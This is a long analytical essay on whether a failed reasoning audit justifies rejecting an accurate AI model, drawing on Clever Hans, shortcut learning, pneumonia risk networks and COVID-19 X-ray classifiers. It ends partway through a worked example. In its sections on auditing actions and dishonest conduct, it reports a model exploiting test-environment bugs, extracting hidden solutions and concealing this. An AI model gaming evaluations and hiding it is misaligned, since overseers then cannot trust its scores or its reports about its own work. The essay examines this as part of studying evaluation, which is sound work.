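# Whether a reasoning audit can justify rejecting an accurate AI model

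## What a reasoning audit examines and what is being decided

Developers usually judge an AI model by its accuracy, the share of test cases on which its final answer is right. A reasoning audit checks how the model reaches its answers. An accurate model can fail the audit if its right answers came from guessing, from information the task does not permit, or from something in the test material that happens to correlate with the right answer. Whoever decides whether to deploy the model, such as a hospital, a bank or the developer, must then decide how much the failed audit should count against the good score.

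The difficulty predates computers. In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that appeared to count, calculate and read, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under varied conditions. He reports in *Clever Hans* that 90 to 100 per cent of the answers were right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10 per cent when the questioner did not. He also fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89 per cent right in the 56 tests where he could see the questioner, but only two answers right in the 35 where he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst could get whatever response he liked by making the movement on purpose.

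The blinders were an early removal test, which takes away a suspected cue to check whether the answer or the accuracy changes. The test's reliability depends on how completely the cue is removed. In an earlier series the blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He got 72 per cent of those right. Combining them with the tests in which he certainly did not see the questioner would have given a success rate of about one half, and Pfungst remarks that one would then have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs at all.

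### The horse photographs

A program for recognising horses later turned out to have a similar fault. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older technique that works from statistics of small image patches. Both classified images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs sorted into twenty classes. On the class "horse", the Fisher vector model scored 80.45 in average precision and the neural network 81.60. Average precision is close to accuracy, but it measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above those without. The difference was not statistically significant, so the scores gave a buyer who wanted to find horses no reason to prefer either model.

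The audit showed that the two models relied on different parts of the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a form of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Their method works backwards through the model's calculation, layer by layer, to divide the output score among the pixels. For the neural network, the largest shares fell on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, the largest shares in some pictures fell on a source tag, a line of copyright text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. Editing the tag out of such a picture stopped the Fisher vector model from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's prediction. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

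This is strong evidence that the model used the tag, but weaker evidence about how much of its score the tag explains, because the demonstrations used example images rather than measuring the drop in score across the whole test set, and four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the attribution maps by similarity, they found four strategies for identifying a horse, based on the horse and rider, the hurdles of a show-jumping course, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The neural network had a similar fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that fills out a picture to a square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by eye.

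### Shortcuts, and why the test score cannot show them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and has the same pattern, so all three rules do well on it and the score can't show which one the network learned. This network had learned location, and its performance fell to the level of random guessing when location no longer predicted the answer.

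In this report, a shortcut is a cue or procedure that yields right answers on the test without doing what the task is meant to require, and a shortcut-driven model is one that owes a material part of its accuracy to shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues instead define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. That definition assumes too much for a decision about deployment, because saying that a model uses a shortcut would then imply that it will fail, and an auditor who has seen only an attribution map has not established that. Under the definition used here, whether a shortcut-driven model will fail is a separate empirical question.

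The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) comes close to this usage. It starts from a task and identifies the input features that are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decision on that correlation. The task therefore has to be specified before a cue can be called a shortcut. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to judge by the bird's own characteristics, but it is what the model should use if the task is to judge by habitat.

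The survey also distinguishes correlations by origin, which affects how long they last. Water appears behind waterbirds because they live near it, so most new photographs will show it too. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is there because of how someone collected them, and it may be missing from the next batch.

### Features, written reasoning and actions

Pfungst and Lapuschkin both audited input features, meaning they asked which information in the case drives the answer. The same kind of audit suits tabular models, which predict from rows of recorded facts such as a borrower's income and payment history. An auditor uses an attribution method to identify a likely cue, then checks it with a removal test because attribution methods can mislead.

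An auditor can also read the steps that many language models write out before answering, known as chain of thought. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Southeast Asian audio recordings, includes an audit of this written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 48.8 per cent of 543 audited items correctly, or about 265. The recording supported the stated reasoning for 86.0 per cent of those correct answers and partly supported it for 5.3 per cent. The other 8.7 per cent (about 23 answers) were "lucky guesses", whose stated reasoning had no support in the recording or contradicted it. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, assigned the labels, and the researchers spot-checked only a small subset, so the percentages include any labelling mistakes it made.

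They also describe only what the model wrote. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the answer. It can be low because the model wrote a tidy argument for an answer it got from a cue, or because it reached the answer properly but wrote a muddled explanation.

An audit can also examine actions, which matters most for models that run programs or operate software. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The audit of the horse photographs changed only how the score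 was interpreted, but GPT-5.6 Sol has no settled score until somebody judges the cheating attempts.

A surprising action is not always a fault. One of the models that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied played a video pinball game better than human players. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, so that the ball repeatedly rolled over a scoring switch. The rules of the game allowed this. Whether it was a fault depends on whether the goal was to score points or to play pinball in the usual way.

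### Four senses of inappropriate reasoning

A model's reasoning may be inappropriate because it relies on an unreliable cue, includes an invalid step, uses a factor the model is forbidden to consider, or involves dishonest or unauthorised conduct. Each is a different reason to reject the model.

When a model relies on an unreliable cue, we have reason to expect errors. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) describe a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. It would be likely to mistake huskies photographed in snow for wolves.

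An answer that depends on an invalid step lacks support even when it is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a general conclusion inferred from a few observed instances. The conclusion may be true, but a user who needed the derivation has not received one, and the same method produces a false result wherever the pattern doesn't hold. Ren and colleagues add that the technique alone does not make a solution invalid, because working through cases is legitimate if the cases cover every possibility.

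Basing a decision on a forbidden ground is objectionable even if it causes no errors. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a bank's AI system that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know why, to make sure that the refusal complies with anti-discrimination law. If the system used the applicant's ethnic origin, the applicant's objection would stand even if this made the system's forecasts of default more accurate.

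Dishonest or unauthorised conduct undermines the evidence of a model's performance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in METR's test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal what it had done. A supervisor who learns this has reason to doubt both the score and whatever else the model reports about its work.

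An audit that finds "bad reasoning" therefore has to specify the fault, since evidence that answers one objection may not answer another. Good results on winter photographs would largely answer the objection to the husky classifier, but the objection to the loan model would remain even if it performed well on next year's borrowers.

### The decision and its two errors

*TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, illustrates the decision with two medical models that give the same correct outputs for a patient. One reasons from the evidence, while the other confuses variables, skips rules and draws on the wrong sources. Both models pass when only their outputs are checked, but the reasoning audit stops the flawed one before deployment. The scenario is invented, however, and *TRUST* stipulates which model is flawed. A real auditor has only a warning, which may be mistaken, so the decision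 has four possible results.

| | Model rejected | Model deployed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning sound enough for the use** | False rejection: users lose a good model and get the fallback | Correct release |
| **Shortcut-driven** | Correct refusal | False acceptance: users get a model that the audit should have stopped |

Two rates describe how reliable an audit is. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases it flags by mistake. Low sensitivity leads to false acceptances, and a high false-alarm rate leads to false rejections. The harm done by a false rejection depends on the fallback, which is whatever people use instead of the rejected model: another model, the existing system, or their own unaided judgement. If the fallback makes more mistakes than the rejected model, a cautious decision to reject does harm. The table fits forbidden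 grounds less well, because a model can use one without being shortcut-driven in any statistical sense. To cover that case, the lower row has to include models disqualified by the grounds they use.

Besides releasing or refusing the model, the decision maker can retest it on material in which the suspected cue is missing or no longer goes with the right answer. Biecek and Samek distinguish the usual test, on a random portion of the original data, from a stricter one on data from another period, region or device. Audit teams in financial institutions apply the stricter test to credit scoring models. Biecek and Samek also link weak validation to misleading results from COVID-19 imaging models. A developer can also repair the model, for instance by deleting the source tags from the horse photographs and retraining it, but the repaired model then needs a new test and a new audit.

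The operator can also restrict the model to conditions where the cue is reliable or where errors do little harm. For example, the Fisher vector model might continue to sort pictures from the collection it was trained on. Another option is to release the model and monitor it, after agreeing on a limit at which it will be withdrawn. Monitoring works only if someone learns the right answer soon enough to act on it, which is easier for a next-day weather forecast than for a thirty-year mortgage.

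People who agree on all this still disagree about whether to reject an accurate model that fails its audit. They differ on whether flawed reasoning predicts later errors, how often audits are mistaken, and how harmful a false rejection is compared with a false acceptance. Some would reject the model because they expect bad reasoning to lead to failure. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that a model of the Clever Hans type "will likely fail" in deployment, and Samek and Müller write that it "will certainly fail". This position depends on the forecast being good. Others would judge by proven outcomes alone and treat a failed audit as, at most, a reason to collect more outcome data. They doubt the forecast, or think that audits raise too many false alarms to justify the models that would be rejected. Still others hold that some grounds for a prediction are wrong in themselves, and would reject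 a model that uses them however well it predicts. They don't need the forecast, but they still need the audit to be right about which grounds the model used, and they have to say how much worse a fallback they would accept to avoid those grounds.

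## The case for rejecting: bad reasoning predicts failure

A hospital buys a model to use on patients it hasn't been tested on. The test score predicts how well the model will work for them only if they resemble the test patients in the respects the model relies on. People who would reject an accurate model for bad reasoning think that the two groups often differ in these respects, and that a reasoning audit can reveal where.

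Their argument starts from the stars and moons example, which illustrates that an ordinary test set shares the accidental patterns of the training data. If one hospital supplied the X-rays of sick patients and another supplied those of healthy ones, and the two stamp their films differently, the stamp will correlate with the diagnosis in both the training and test data. A model that uses this shortcut will score higher on the test, so a developer who picks the best-scoring candidate may pick the one that relies on the stamp most.

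Suppose two models each get 90 per cent right on such a test, in which sick and healthy patients are equally common. One uses the lungs and the other uses the stamp, which matches the diagnosis on 90 per cent of the films. At a hospital that stamps all its films alike, the lung model should still get about 90 per cent right, while the stamp model gets 50 per cent, the same as guessing. An audit that identifies the stamp model therefore lowers the forecast of its accuracy at that hospital by 40 points, without any new test cases.

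That forecast still depends on whether the stamp continues to indicate the answer. If *h* is the probability that it does, the stamp reader's expected accuracy is 0.9*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*), or 0.5 + 0.4*h*. If *h* is 0.9, this is 86 per cent, a modest loss. The audit can establish that accuracy depends on *h*, but estimating *h* requires knowing why the cue went with the answer and whether that reason holds where the model will work. To claim that a Clever Hans model "will certainly fail" is in effect to set *h* to zero. A more defensible claim is that relying on a cue with no stable tie to the task lowers the accuracy we should expect, however high the test score.

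### Equal scores, different models

This matters because models with equal scores often rely on different things, as D'Amour and colleagues (2022) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on the test. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, and D'Amour and colleagues think this is a key reason why models behave unexpectedly in use. Their evidence comes from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics. In a Google Research summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, they add that behaviour in deployment can vary even between training runs of the same procedure.

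An older experiment shows something similar across different methods. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models to predict which hospital patients would survive pneumonia, training them on 9,847 patients and testing them on another 4,352. Each model had to name a given fraction of the patients as survivors, and its error rate was the share of those patients who died. At every fraction from 10 to 60 per cent, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that most comparisons would need a test on tens or hundreds of thousands of patients to establish whether a model was really better than logistic regression, the standard statistical method.

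They then checked whether five of the models had made their mistakes on the same patients. When each model named about 30 per cent of the patients as survivors, 31 of the patients named by at least one model died. Twelve of these had been named by only one model, and just one had been named by all five. The models also used different information. One needed nine facts about each patient, while a neural network used all 46. Some of the disagreement must be chance, since patients near a cut-off can fall on either side of it for trivial reasons. But the error rates would have given a hospital almost no basis for choosing between these models, even though the choice would have affected which patients it sent home.

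### The pneumonia network

The same research effort produced the best-known case of an accurate model that its developers refused to use, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s a project in the United States tried to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Its most accurate models were neural networks. On one of the project's two datasets, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other, the network's lead was only about 0.02. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

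The project also tried a system that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read it, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought about it and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually admitted such patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to notice trouble with their breathing and seek help sooner. Their care was good enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients.

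The rule was therefore accurate for the patients in the data but dangerous as a guide to whom to admit. It held only because patients with asthma received intensive treatment, and a model that called them low-risk could have led a hospital to withhold that treatment. In most cases of shortcut learning, the cue stops predicting the outcome because the model is used in a new setting. Here, following the model's own recommendations would have made the cue unreliable. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating its costs would be right to use the same pattern, since its customers with asthma will go on receiving intensive treatment. So the rule is a shortcut for the admission decision but not for the insurer's forecast.

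A test on past patients could not reveal the danger, because it scored the model against outcomes under the treatment those patients had received. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 1997. Their data covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma rule is a case where that assumption is false.

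A later analysis of the more successful network shows the difficulty more clearly. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used it to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care among 686 test patients. Doctors had treated 280 of them at home, and five (1.8 per cent) had such an outcome. The network would have sent 394 home, of whom five (1.3 per cent) had one. Cooper and colleagues estimated that American emergency departments would have saved about 1.5 billion dollars a year, at 1994 prices, by following the network. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. The researchers say they do not know whether this is true. A patient with asthma who avoided all of these outcomes because of prompt hospital care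 counted as a success for the network if it recommended home.

Nobody used the network clinically. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a visible weight they could set to zero or reverse.

### Whether the refusal was right

One objection is that the researchers rejected the network because of a rule they had found in a different model. In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Caruana was later less certain. He is "pretty sure" in his account of February 2017, and writes "probably" in the slides for a talk that August (Caruana 2017). The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Asthma was among the network's inputs, the pattern was in the data, and two simpler methods had both found it, so it would be surprising if a more flexible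 one had missed it. But this doesn't show how much asthma lowered the network's estimate for a given patient, because a network can give asthma a lot of weight in a young patient and very little in an old one with failing kidneys.

The researchers could have found out simply by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in some patients' records, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the predicted risk fell. This is a kind of removal test, and it works on a model that nobody can read.

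However, confirming the asthma rule would not have settled the matter, because the main reason for the refusal was that Caruana and colleagues could not tell what else in the network needed repair. They list several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients or without the asthma entry. But perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy was protective. The rule learner had exposed the asthma pattern by luck, and a more accurate model might have picked up others that the rule learner had missed.

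Two decades later they had better grounds for that suspicion. They fitted a newer kind of model to the records of the 14,199 patients from the 1997 study. This model adds up a separate risk score for each fact about the patient, plus a few scores for pairs of facts, and displays each as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, as well as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, though they say that someone would have to investigate before editing the model. The 1990s project had not noticed either of the last two patterns. This doesn't prove that the old network used them, but the data did contain more misleading patterns than the one the researchers knew about.

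The refusal also gave up less accuracy than the usual comparison of 0.86 with 0.77 suggests. Those figures are the AUCs of the network and logistic regression, which Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 as 0.863 and 0.774. In the same results, a readable system of rules scored 0.851, about a hundredth of a point below the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had itself scored 0.829 with half as much training data, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way it selected variables may have lowered its score.

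I think a developer in the same position should make the same choice, because the network was only slightly more accurate than a readable rival and the outcome data lacked exactly the cases that mattered. But the episode is weaker evidence that bad reasoning predicts failure than its fame implies. No trial of the network took place, so nobody knows whether it would have sent patients with asthma home, or whether their doctors would have overruled it. Moreover, the researchers rejected the network because they could not audit it, not because they had found a fault in it. Anyone who always rejected models for that reason would have to reject almost every neural network, including those with no readable rival of similar accuracy.

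### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) comes closer to testing the forecast, because it measured neural networks' performance at other hospitals as well as examining their reasoning. Several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave et al. noticed that these groups had taken the positive and negative images from different sources, so any systematic difference between the sources would match the diagnosis perfectly.

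They built networks of the same type and trained them on a similar collection. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, and the positives were 408 images that volunteers had gathered from scientific articles and websites. The networks did very well on held-back images from this collection but lost half of their predictive performance on a second collection, from the region of Valencia in Spain.

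DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish collection, which they had expected to be cleaner because its positives and negatives came from one region and were published by one research team. These networks also did well on Spanish data and poorly on the other collection. Using simpler models did not narrow the gap. The gap also remained when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. This makes it less likely that the networks had learned real signs that the Spanish patients happened not to show.

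They used feature attribution maps to find the cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed the side markers.

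Both methods only suggest cues, so the researchers also altered the images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region up to the top border of an image, which imitates a difference in how the patient stood, also raised the odds. Together with the lost performance, this is good evidence that the networks relied on irrelevant cues and that doing so hurt their performance. But DeGrave and colleagues tested copies they had built themselves, and they acknowledge that the data were close to the worst case, so we can infer little about how often a model with better data has the same fault.

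DeGrave and colleagues' most useful point for the dispute is that the half of the performance that survived need not be real skill, because some shortcuts work in both collections. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both. The difference in positioning also carried over from one to the other. If more of the infected patients are men in both places, a network that recognises men will seem to detect COVID-19 in both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease, though they did not measure how much of the surviving half each shortcut explained.

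This shows that a good score at an outside hospital cannot rule out that a model uses shortcuts. But if a shortcut still gives right answers there, the prediction that it would fail was wrong, and a defender of rejection has to say what the harm is. In this case, the harm is that the model can be useless, or worse, for decisions about individual patients even when its overall accuracy holds up. A doctor who already knows that the patient is a man learns nothing from a network that has inferred the same thing from his X-ray, and the network's errors will fall on infected women and healthy men.

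### Whether current models still do this

The pneumonia networks date from the 1990s and the COVID-19 networks from 2020. Developers now often take large models that someone else has trained on many images and adapt them to a particular task. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, looked for signs that the problem persists in such models. They applied thirteen detection methods to each model's internal numerical summaries of chest X-rays, to see whether these carried information about the patient's sex, age or race beyond what the diagnosis would explain. They tested seven models on 2,000 images from one American collection and four on about 1,500 from another. The models included RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, both made for medical images.

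In every model at least some of the detectors found such information, but the strength of the finding depends on which detectors are counted. Three of the thirteen also raised an alarm on every batch of artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, three to five flagged sex in the first collection and two or three in the second. For age and race, the count was three or four in the first and two in the second. These lower counts, which Cajas and colleagues themselves recommend, are weak evidence for a strong claim.

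In addition, the summary might contain the patient's sex without the model using it to diagnose. The study did not measure whether the models lose accuracy when the relation between sex and disease changes, which is the failure the argument predicts. Cajas and colleagues do cite earlier work in which models that encode such attributes more strongly tend to show larger performance gaps between groups, and in which less demographic information was associated with better results across institutions. These findings support the argument, though they are correlations.

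They also cite other kinds of documented shortcut. One model detected collapsed lungs by the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat them. As with asthma, the data reflected treatment that patients had already received. The model could therefore do well on patients who were already diagnosed but poorly on the untreated patients for whom a hospital would want it.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, a review by Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), still treats shortcuts as a risk for medical models and recommends attribution maps, tests with altered inputs and repeated expert review. It reports no new measurements. Its main example is the COVID-19 networks, which it attributes to Google Health, although DeGrave and colleagues worked at the University of Washington. On this evidence, the conditions for shortcut learning remain in current medical image models, but the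 size of the resulting loss is uncertain, and the 2020 figure of one half can't be assumed to apply.

### Whether better tests would have been enough

A critic can accept all of these failures and still see no need to examine the models' reasoning. On this view, the test on Spanish X-rays exposed the COVID-19 networks' failure, and the attribution maps only explained it. If developers had tested on outside data from the start, they would have rejected the models on accuracy alone.

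The critic is right about the half of the performance that vanished. An outside test measures the loss directly, whereas an audit only gives reason to expect one, so a hospital that can run such a test should. The surviving half is harder to check, because finding out whether a network is recognising men rather than disease requires a test set in which sex and infection are unrelated. The hospital will assemble one only if it already suspects that sex matters. The same goes for beam direction, positioning, side markers and every other feature of an X-ray, and no test set can vary all of them at once. D'Amour and colleagues call it "a major challenge" to design stress tests that cover the ways in which a model may fail, in a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*. An audit helps by narrowing the search. If an attribution map highlights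 the side markers, for example, the hospital can easily swap them and see whether the model's predictions change.

The critic might reply that swapping markers is just a better test, and the disagreement is partly about terminology. But the swap does not test whether the answer is right. Even without knowing the diagnosis, DeGrave and colleagues could see that a letter in the corner of the film should not change the predicted odds, because the letter has nothing to do with the disease. The swap is therefore a reasoning audit by the definition used here, so a critic who wants such tests has already accepted a good part of the case for audits.

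The proposal faces a more serious obstacle in the pneumonia case, because the test that would have settled the matter is to send some patients with asthma home and count the deaths. Cooper and colleagues considered the general form of this test in 1997, a trial that assigns pneumonia patients at random to home or hospital, and ruled it out as unethical. They proposed instead to randomise the clinicians, giving only some of them the model's predictions. That design is reasonable, but it still exposes patients to the model, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the trial is safe to begin. Caruana and his colleagues faced that decision, since their project's aim was a clinical trial. They had no outcomes for the cases that worried them, but they did have the doctors' knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could use that knowledge only by examining what the model had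 learned.

So the objection is strongest when someone can collect right answers for cases where the suspected cue no longer predicts them. In those cases, an audit mainly helps decide what to test, and the test result should override it. When getting those answers would require harming people or would take too long, the audit may be the best evidence available. But an audit can be incomplete, just as a test can. The rule learner of the 1990s revealed the problem with asthma but missed those with chest pain and chronic lung disease, so a team that corrected only the asthma rule and declared the model sound would have been wrong.

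## The case for judging by outcomes alone

Medicine has long accepted treatments without knowing why they work, and people who would judge a model by its outcomes alone argue from this precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report that critics of explanation apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that once a trial has shown that a tool works, seeing inside it is secondary. Cinà and colleagues reject that conclusion.

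Doctors have also relied on convincing mechanisms that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work.

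These cases show that reasoning that looks sound often fails. They are weaker evidence against the auditor's claim that unsound reasoning predicts failure. Companies seldom test a drug in trials without some idea of why it might work, so we can't tell from the record of failed drugs how drugs without such a rationale would have done. The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, because aspirin acts on body chemistry, which is much the same from one hospital to the next, while a model's accuracy may depend on how a hospital stamps its X-rays.

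### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the position a philosophical basis they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor has good reason to believe a model's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the doctor cannot follow that process. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: checks against known solutions and experimental data, robustness analysis (to test whether a result is merely an artefact of the model), a history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement.

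Babic and colleagues also argue that explanations do not give doctors a real understanding of a model. Suppose a second program explains a skin cancer classifier by reporting that the classifier weighs the size, shape and colour of a mole. The explanation is appealing, but the doctor has no reason to think it is accurate, because nobody can follow the second program either. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call what the doctor gains "ersatz understanding".

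This is a good argument against relying on an explanation that nobody has checked. But if a good record can justify trusting a process people cannot follow, it could also justify trusting an attribution method, for example one that has found cues researchers planted in a model. An auditor can also check an individual finding with a removal test. So reliabilism makes the value of audits depend on how often they are right, and gives no reason to dismiss them all.

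Durán and Jongsma also don't judge by outcomes alone. Their indicators of reliability include robustness analysis and expert judgement, which involve more than counting right answers, as well as transparency. They also think reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. For example, a reliable algorithm might identify a premature baby as being at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and the algorithm's accuracy doesn't settle which of them is right.

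A model can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A model that relies on a shortcut is reliable wherever the cue it uses still predicts the right answer. Any claim that such a model is reliable therefore needs to specify where, and for how long, people will use it.

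### Direct evidence from the place of use

The strongest argument for judging by outcomes alone is that a model can be tested where it will be used. The imaginary model that read the stamp on X-rays got 90 per cent right at one hospital and 50 per cent at another. An audit would show that its accuracy depends entirely on the stamp. A test on 100 local patients would show which of the two hospitals a new one resembles, because chance typically moves a score from 100 patients by only three to five percentage points.

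The test result holds only as long as the stamp stays the same. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machine a year later, accuracy can fall to 50 per cent even if the original test was done correctly. Someone who knew about the stamp would know to watch for that change. A shortcut can also survive a move between hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues warned, so a good local score does not prove that the model recognises the disease.

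Someone who judges by outcomes would say that the asthma rule in the pneumonia case was a correct forecast that the hospital would have put to the wrong use. On this view, the remedy is to state which decision a model has been shown to make well and forbid its use for others, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. The pneumonia model might even be useful for finding patients who need more care than they usually get.

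This is a fair reading, and nobody needed to inspect the network to reach it, because Cooper and colleagues had already acknowledged the gap in their data. The inspection added that people with asthma were among those likely to suffer, which would help a hospital considering a trial decide whom to exclude.

### Cues that look wrong to people

Auditors have to judge whether a cue belongs to the task, and they can be wrong. One hospital AI system associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. Doctors may order the test mainly for patients whose condition worries them, so its presence in the record could help predict readmission whatever the result. An auditor who rejected the cue because a negative result couldn't plausibly cause readmission would then discard useful information.

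Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related objection in 2021. According to Cinà and colleagues, they argued that explanations can help users understand a model in general but not decide about one patient, because users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense in the individual case and rely on unwarranted intuition instead. The difficulty is greatest with images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. The maps may also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study that compared seven heat map methods with human experts on ten conditions in chest X-rays.

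Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection is much weaker for health records, where each input has a plain meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's weight and blood glucose, a doctor can consider whether these are sensible grounds. The doctor may also notice that the model has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. They are right about what the inputs mean, but the cocaine test shows that such an input can still have an obscure connection with the outcome.

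Explanations can also make doctors less careful. In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see how it weighed the evidence. She concluded that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of gaps in its training data.

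Both objections concern explanations shown to a doctor who is treating a patient. A developer examining a model before release has more time, can look at thousands of cases, and can alter the inputs to check a suspicion. Ghassemi recommended "aggressive audits" to find bias, and thought that explanations should serve that purpose. Her work supports validating a model thoroughly and not offering doctors an explanation as a substitute, but it is a poor basis for ignoring a failed audit.

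### What removing a cue can cost

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting a cue can make a model less accurate, even when the auditor is right that the cue is spurious and the cue contains no information that the legitimate inputs lack.

In a small version of their argument, each case has two legitimate facts, *a* and *b*, and the right answer is always 2*a* + 2*b*. Each case also has a spurious cue, *s*, which equals *a* + *kb* for some fixed number *k*. The developer has one training case, in which *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the cue is 1 and the answer is 2.

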